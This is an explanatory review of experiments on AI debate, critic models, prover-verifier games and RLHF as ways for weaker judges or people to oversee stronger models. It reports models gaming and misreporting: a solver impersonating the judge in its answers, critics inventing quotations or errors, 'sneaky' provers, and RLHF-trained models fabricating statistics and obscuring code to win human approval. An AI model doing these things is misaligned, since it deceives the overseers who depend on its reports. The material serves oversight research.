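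The title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* mentions none of these conditions, so a reader could easily take it as a claim about persuasion in general. In the paper, Khan and colleagues limit the finding to "our domain" and call it weak evidence that debate produces truthful information under optimal play. They also report that in their earlier trials, debate mostly failed to help judges who had the same information as the debaters.

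## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

When the judge can see the whole problem, an honest debater can only point to the faulty step in the opponent's reasoning, and the judge has to recognize that it is faulty. This makes a reasoning gap between debaters and judge a harder test of debate than an information gap, where the honest debater can quote text the judge hasn't seen. When the gap is in reasoning, debate helps only with questions that the judge would get wrong alone but can settle once someone shows her where to look.

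Debate can also reduce accuracy more when the judge sees the whole problem, because she may already do well without it, whereas a judge who cannot read the story is close to guessing. Suppose she would answer 70% of questions correctly on her own. If debates correct half of her mistakes and talk her out of a tenth of her correct answers, her accuracy rises to 78%. If they talk her out of a quarter of her correct answers, it falls to 67.5%. Debate therefore has to produce higher accuracy than the judge answering alone, not just higher accuracy than consultancy.

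### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These five covered school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science, general academic subjects and common misconceptions. The ninth used images, which the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and that model and three weaker ones judged them.

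Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the researchers considered consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Debate compared much less favourably with direct answering on the five text-only sets where nothing was hidden from the judge.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering directly |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest judge | Lower |
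| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05, and GPT-3.5's *p*-value is only just below that.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The mistakes on common misconceptions had more varied causes, but half involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour.

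Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was part of the problem, since developers train and test models mainly on answering questions, not on judging debates. They suggested training judges for the task but did not test the idea.

Five debaters were rated by how often they won one-round debates, to test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. All five had a truth advantage, meaning they did better when arguing for the correct answer. On the sets with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On the sets where the judge saw the whole problem, ratings and judge accuracy both varied less, and the truth advantage did not clearly grow with the rating. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy found in the QuALITY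 experiments was therefore weak at best when nothing was hidden from the judge.

A smaller replication on school mathematics found no link. It paired correct solutions with 100 wrong answers and their supposed proofs, and used seven debaters and four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct answering. The judges also disagreed about which debaters were persuasive. Both OpenAI judges rated GPT-3.5 Turbo the most persuasive, while both of Meta's Llama judges ranked the stronger GPT-4o last. These ratings may partly have measured how closely a debater's style resembled the judge's own.

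In ordinary use, an AI system usually chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by looking only at cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen. On the text-only question sets where judges saw the whole problem, that answer was correct 84% of the time. Judges who heard a single consultant tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. Judges who also heard an opposing debater caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected more of the correct ones. When the consultant is usually right, adding an opponent can easily lower overall accuracy, but it may still be worthwhile in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake.

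### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) went further by not assigning sides. A proposer model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic model decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

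The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. They measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1*, which averages one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. Each score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it applies that label) and recall (the share of such solutions it finds). A judge that accepts every solution from a proposer who is right 60% of the time has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

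| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
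| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

A full debate improved on one-sided defence by 14 to 16 points with the first three pairings but made no significant difference with the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

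Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic meets two conditions. It must be better at checking solutions than at producing them, and it must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. The first condition isn't enough by itself, since it held in all five pairings and two of them showed no gain. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge, or less than a point better.

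The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. For example, if the critic says a program fails on a certain input, the judge should trace the program on that input. The researchers reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge made such a check. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 88–100% of the reviewed cases, with or without a critic. The rate fell from 82% without a critic to 31% in full debates with gpt-oss, and from 67% to 53% with the smaller Qwen pair.

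Both conditions failed in the same two of the five pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more, and the sample is small. The evidence for the second condition is also ambiguous. Judges who gained from debate ended up within three points of the critic's own score, as they would have if they had simply copied its verdicts. The researchers later suggested that the judges were probably copying often. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong, although the critic may also have made its mistakes on harder problems.

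More checking does not always help either, because the judge can make mistakes in its checks. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding. In a sample of debates where the judge had overruled two debaters who were both right, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pair's score without a critic rose from 69 to 77, and the benefit of debate halved to about 7 points.

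The critic also helps a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller model as judge, the score without a critic rose to 80.5 while the score with one hardly changed, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3. Even so, the smaller judge with a critic did slightly better than the larger judge without one.

Macro-F1 can favour debate because it scores judges higher for using both labels, even if they are guessing. The researchers therefore recalculated the results as ordinary accuracy. Debate still raised accuracy by about 8 points with the larger Qwen pair and 11 with each of the puzzle pairings. The researchers also added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge was 5 points more accurate after a debate than after a one-sided defence. But its macro-F1 was no higher with debate than when it saw only the solution, so for this judge debate mainly undid the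 harm from hearing one side.

The critic in these experiments was free to agree, and nobody selected the arguments for persuasiveness. The gains are therefore better evidence that an independent second opinion helps than that a contest between advocates does. When the researchers instead used two consultants who each defended their own solution to the programming problems, the larger Qwen pair's judge did not improve significantly and the smaller pair's judge did worse.

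### The same debates judged by people and by AI models

The judges in both of these studies were language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used people as well. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements for three rounds. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

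The study included 507 people across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which matches an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched to the correct answer with the number who switched away from it, gave *p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. In the consultancy experiment, the change in accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

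The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If people who had guessed wrongly guessed again, the group's accuracy would rise without any help from the debate. The two groups also ended only nine points apart, a difference that chance could easily produce with groups of this size.

Combining several people's judgments gave better results. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by each person's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help further.

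The AI judges had mixed results. The table compares people with six of the models, which received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
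| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

All of these models except the smallest were far more accurate than people even after the debate, though the paper's title could suggest that people judged better. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so the debaters could teach them little and might mislead them.

To create more room for correction, the researchers also instructed AI judges to start from either a true or a false general view of the topic. Debate then raised accuracy from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false view may have been following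 instructions rather than failing to recognize the better argument.

Human judges, by contrast, lacked facts that the debaters knew, even though nobody hid a text from them. The gap between judges and debaters was therefore more one of information than of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were difficult because of specialized content and did not require long chains of reasoning. Their result is some evidence that debate can inform people about unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't show that people can follow a better argument when they already have all the facts.

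### Letting the advocates persuade each other

If advocates reason better than the judge, they may also be better at judging each other's arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a protocol without fixed sides. Two models that have given different answers exchange arguments for up to five turns, stopping if they agree. In each turn, both look for the *crux*, the disputed premise, inference or smaller question that explains their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After the exchange, a weaker judge reads it and answers the question.

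Suppose two models disagree about the answer to a chemistry problem because one assumes that a reaction releases heat and the other that it absorbs heat. In a debate, each would keep defending its final answer, but in the collaborative protocol they would examine that assumption, and either model could change its answer if its assumption proved wrong.

The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The table shows average accuracy for the two pairs of advocates, with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B as judges.

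| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two consultants, no interaction | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Collaborative protocol | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better advocate's initial answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, judges averaged 62.1% with the collaborative protocol and 49.2% with debate. Picking at random between the two advocates' answers would have given 50%, so the debates helped these judges find the candidate answers but not choose between them. Judges did better when they read each advocate's case separately, which suggests that the adversarial replies made the truth harder to recognize. At least for judges this weak, that is the opposite of what should happen if lies are easier to refute than to tell.

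The advantage over debate came mostly from the second pair of advocates. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the collaborative protocol did worse than two separate consultants, and always trusting Claude's initial answer would have done better than either. GPT-4o was easily swayed, changing its answer in 86% of its moves. More than a third of all its moves were from the correct answer to the wrong one.

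Jiang and colleagues also present a theorem that the collaborative protocol beats debate when the judge is weak enough. They assume that a judge with no ability chooses at random between opposing answers and that the advocates' confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right. The result is unsurprising under those assumptions, because advocates who can recognize their own mistakes will settle disputes better than a coin toss.

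The advocates reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the judge rarely determined the outcome. When the advocates agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never caught it. The collaborative protocol avoids rewarding a model for persuading a weak judge, but it also removes an opponent that has a reason to expose a shared mistake. The researchers assume the models are generally trying to find the truth, and say a fundamentally dishonest model would be a problem for both protocols.

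More capable judges needed the advocates' agreement less. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advocates, the weakest judges on each set of questions scored 6.3 points higher under the collaborative protocol than under debate, but the stronger judges scored about 3 to 4 points higher under debate.

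## Training debaters to win by reinforcement learning

Most of the debaters described so far were ordinary language models instructed to argue. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025), the researchers who ran the 2024 study of nine tasks suspected that this was one reason debate had helped so little. Reinforcement learning trains the model to win, and it optimizes for winning far longer than best-of-*N* does. A trick that works a few times early in training can end up in nearly every answer. The model can also carry a trick from one question to the next, whereas best-of-*N* starts over with each question.

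When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on reading questions, they assigned the sides, so training could only change how well the model argued. In the experiments below, a model called the *solver* works out an answer and defends it, so rewarding it for persuading the judge also affects which answers it gives. The main outcome is therefore the solver's accuracy. Judge accuracy matters mostly because the solver is trained on the judge's verdicts.

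### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater. The solver, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen, so training did not change it. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out test problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

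In the baseline condition, the judge reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour. In a debate, a critic first writes a short critique, the judge reads both texts, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and training in either role updates the same weights. Neither the judge nor the other player sees a player's private reasoning.

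The researchers withheld the true answers from both conditions and used them only to measure the results. They also trained another solver on the true answers, as a rough upper limit. A judge would be unnecessary for mathematics if answers were available, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a summary, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that they care about tasks without such a check. For example, a coding agent should write maintainable code, but passing tests does not prove that the code is maintainable.

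To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 57 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.77. If the solver learns to get 32 of the 40 wrong solutions accepted instead of 8, its average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.89, but the MCC drops to 0.23. The MCC is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions, so it is closely related to the covariance discussed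 earlier, which determines whether selecting on a score makes arguments truer.

### What the solver learned without a critic

In the baseline, reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to write the judge's opinion for it by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Over the same period, the judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

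One published transcript shows how this works. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver had to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed after lunch. It reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile and assumed that letter 9 always comes next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. If *k* older letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The solver then wrote a long run of approving remarks, attributed them to the critic and the judge, and called the result an "Easy win". The real judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted 128.

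Such tricks carry over easily from one question to another. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the solver trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the solver trained to please the judge. The researchers suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on every question, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. If that is right, a long training run on any mixture of questions will tend to produce general-purpose tricks, even if only a few of the questions reward them at first.

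Two remedies that did not use a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two separate attempts at a problem and chose the better one, and the solver learned to exploit this even faster. Unlike the two answers in the reading experiments, two attempts at a mathematics problem may both be wrong, and the judge must still reward one. The other remedy made the solver write in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

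### What changed with a critic

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, but the whole gap was less than five percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy lasted with the critic. The baseline's 72.6% was its peak, and a developer without an answer key would not know when training had reached it. The MCC also stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

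The size of the difference at the peak is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent. They pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, which differed in word limits or instructions, and did only one run that trained on true answers. They also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking may therefore come from slower training.

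The critic did sometimes behave as the theory requires. In another transcript, the solver was minimizing an expression and needed a cubic equation to have three positive roots, but it checked only a necessary condition for this, not a sufficient one. The critic replied in a few sentences that the equation has only one real root at the solver's supposed minimum, and the judge rejected the answer. At other times the critic quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

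The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded anything, and it behaved the same way whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack. A critic that earns 1 − *r* gains nothing by admitting that the solver is right.

The same pressure could also favour the truth. In a further test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. At first it obeyed, sometimes even mentioning the instruction in its solution. Training on the judge's verdicts then taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. Training did not have this effect on a critic told to mislead. When the judge was weakened, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge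 kept accepting them. Kenton and colleagues regard instructing a model to deceive as a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than deception learned in training.

It is also unclear how strongly the two players challenged each other. When a model trains against itself, a steady win rate can mean that both roles are improving or that neither is. To find out which, the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training. The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of the run and the critic for only the first 25%. So accuracy held up against a critic that had stopped improving fairly early, but a critic that kept getting more persuasive might have found the judge's weaknesses too.

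### Critics that exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their preliminary runs. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced. But a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the limit also rules out some of the help that debate is supposed to provide. The researchers think that training debaters will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players, which is a large qualification to the paper's title.

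A weaker judge made the critic's behaviour worse. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem. The critic then routinely invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using capitals and bold type for emphasis. Khan and colleagues' experiments used a program to verify quotations, but this one did not. The judge had the problem and the solution, so it could have checked the quotations itself, but it was easily swayed.

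When the solver could reply to the critic, training with the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. The rebuttals were poor arguments, written in capitals and full of accusations against the critic, but the exchange still drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Verdicts can improve without either side becoming more honest, as long as the two sides' exaggerations don't cancel out the evidence.

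To test whether their critic could have done better, Kenton and colleagues also froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or wrong learned to do this well. A critic rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly, although it had the same underlying ability to tell good solutions from bad. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have rarely changed its initial verdict. Persuading the judge in this setup is harder than ordinary debate in one respect, since the critic must also defend correct solutions. Still, the result casts some doubt on Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A critic may recognize a mistake and still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it, whereas length and emphasis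 sway the judge immediately.

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who found more exploitation. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in strong language regardless of their quality, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke last, it first agreed that the solution was right, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

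A solver can improve while its judge becomes less accurate. Suppose 80% of the solver's solutions are correct. A judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but rewards wrong solutions as much as correct ones. Now suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject most solutions, so that the judge accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is now right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution is four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favours accuracy. The solver can learn from this difference in acceptance rates even though the judge's verdicts are too inaccurate to rely on.

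Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast between the two experiments to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of the problems in their experiment, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning. The word limit seems at least as likely to explain the contrast, given how Kenton and colleagues' own critic behaved without one.

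### Does the critic need to compete?

In a debate experiment, the critic brings both another opinion and an incentive to attack. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to separate the two using best-of-*N* as a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some versions 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge read each exchange and gave the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could use these scores to calculate the effect of optimizing the solver, the critic or both, where an optimized critic chooses the critique that most lowers the judge's probability and an optimized solver chooses the solution with the highest probability after critique.

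The experiment used 28 difficult problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proof, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. When solutions were selected by the judge's score alone, accuracy on the programming problems fell as the win rate rose, but accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised it further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Optimizing the critic made almost no difference to average accuracy. The experiment had too few problems to detect a small benefit.

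On individual problems, the optimized critic did help when it could produce a numerical counterexample. In one programming problem, about a random walk on a tree, the solver had guessed a general formula. The simplest case that exposes the error is a star with two points, where a token starts at the centre and moves at random until it has visited both. The formula gives an average of 6 moves. An ordinary critique worked through this case, also got 6, and left the solution with a 59% chance of winning. The most damaging critique claimed that the answer is 4, and the solution's chance fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the token takes one move to reach the first point and then needs an average of two attempts, of two moves each, to reach the other. The critique was therefore right that the formula fails but wrong about the figure, though Arcadia Alignment presents it as a successful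 counterexample. Selecting for damage favoured a definite number that looked checkable, and here that happened to support the correct verdict.

A follow-up analysis suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's scores over multiple critiques, which greatly improved accuracy. Picking out the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' results with a critic who was free to agree.

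Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite. When they used a critic that did not learn alongside the solver, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse, and they concluded that training both together is essential. The two findings may be compatible, because training gives a solver thousands of problems on which to learn what a fixed critic misses, while a best-of-*N* search works on only one. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot show tricks that work across questions. But the evidence for training the critic is also thin, since Kenton and colleagues report those runs only in passing.

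### Training the judge as well

Prover–verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, train the judge along with the solver, so the solver's target changes during training, as it would not with a frozen judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely they are to be correct.

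In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the true answers. They then train the prover in two roles. The *helpful* prover is rewarded for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the *sneaky* prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing. The next verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. Ideally, the result has two properties borrowed from the theory of proofs. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. The verifier sees one solution at a time, so the arrangement resembles consultancy more than debate.

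To test soundness, the researchers trained fresh provers against each verifier, rewarding some of them only for convincingness. Such an attack counted as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Against verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, these attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round. Against verifiers trained with a hundredth, none succeeded after the initial round, at least within 8,000 training steps. Optimizing purely for persuasion can thus make a model wrong most of the time, and how soon this happens depends heavily on the judge's ability and its experience with earlier deceptions. The method also needs the verifier to be smaller than the prover. A verifier of equal size did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

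Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that convince a small model are easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds per solution. When training had rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When training included the verifier, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over successive rounds and the sneaky prover's less accurately, although the latter result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. What works on a small verifier apparently carries over to people, for dishonest explanations as well as honest ones.

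The prover wrote clear solutions but answered about 60% of the test problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. The researchers call this difference the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid it by first training a solver for accuracy and freezing it. A *translator* then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer, while a sneaky translator, which is given the true answer, writes convincing cases for wrong ones. With small models, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained by a method close to the older one. The 22.3% may be unfairly low, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof.

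The translations became shorter and more orderly over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, because it presents whatever answer it receives. Like the original game, this one uses known correct answers throughout training, both to teach the verifier and to reward the provers. It can therefore teach a model to explain answers that someone can already grade, but it does not cover the questions for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

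## Training a single model for approval

In the mathematics experiments above, an AI judge supplied the reward. Developers of commercial chatbots also train on human ratings, and the resulting model usually talks to users without a critic. Whether this training favours truth depends on what the raters reward and whether the model can get high ratings more easily than by being right.

### How ratings become a reward

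A rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r_B* − *r_A*)).

The *Bradley–Terry model* relates raters' preferences to scores, using the same form as the Elo formula for chess players. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score should be about 1 point higher than B's. The chatbot then trains on these scores, which don't record why the raters preferred A.

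*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes the correctness of an answer, the approval of a person with limited time, and the reward model's imitation of that approval. Besides the overoptimization described earlier, approval itself can differ from correctness. This is hard to notice because developers who spot-check answers also have limited time. Raters may miss an error and so reward whatever concealed it, or they may prefer a false answer because it agrees with the user.

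### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to convince human evaluators that its wrong answers are correct. One model picked one of two answers to a QuALITY reading question and argued for it. They trained this model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated human judgments from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Another model wrote programs and received a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose that rule because people in a pilot study checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

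They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the model's answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, debate judgments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
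|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues emphasize the increases of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming. The models' accuracy barely improved. When the reward was based on debate judgments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

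Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it made up plausible statistics and picked out real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. It also stopped contradicting itself. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which gave the error away. Consistency improves an argument for either side, so some of what the model learned was ordinary good writing, but it also removed clues that the evaluators had relied on.

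The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of these tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

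### A dispute about the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from that text. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

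They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They concluded that the missing text had caused the reward hacking.

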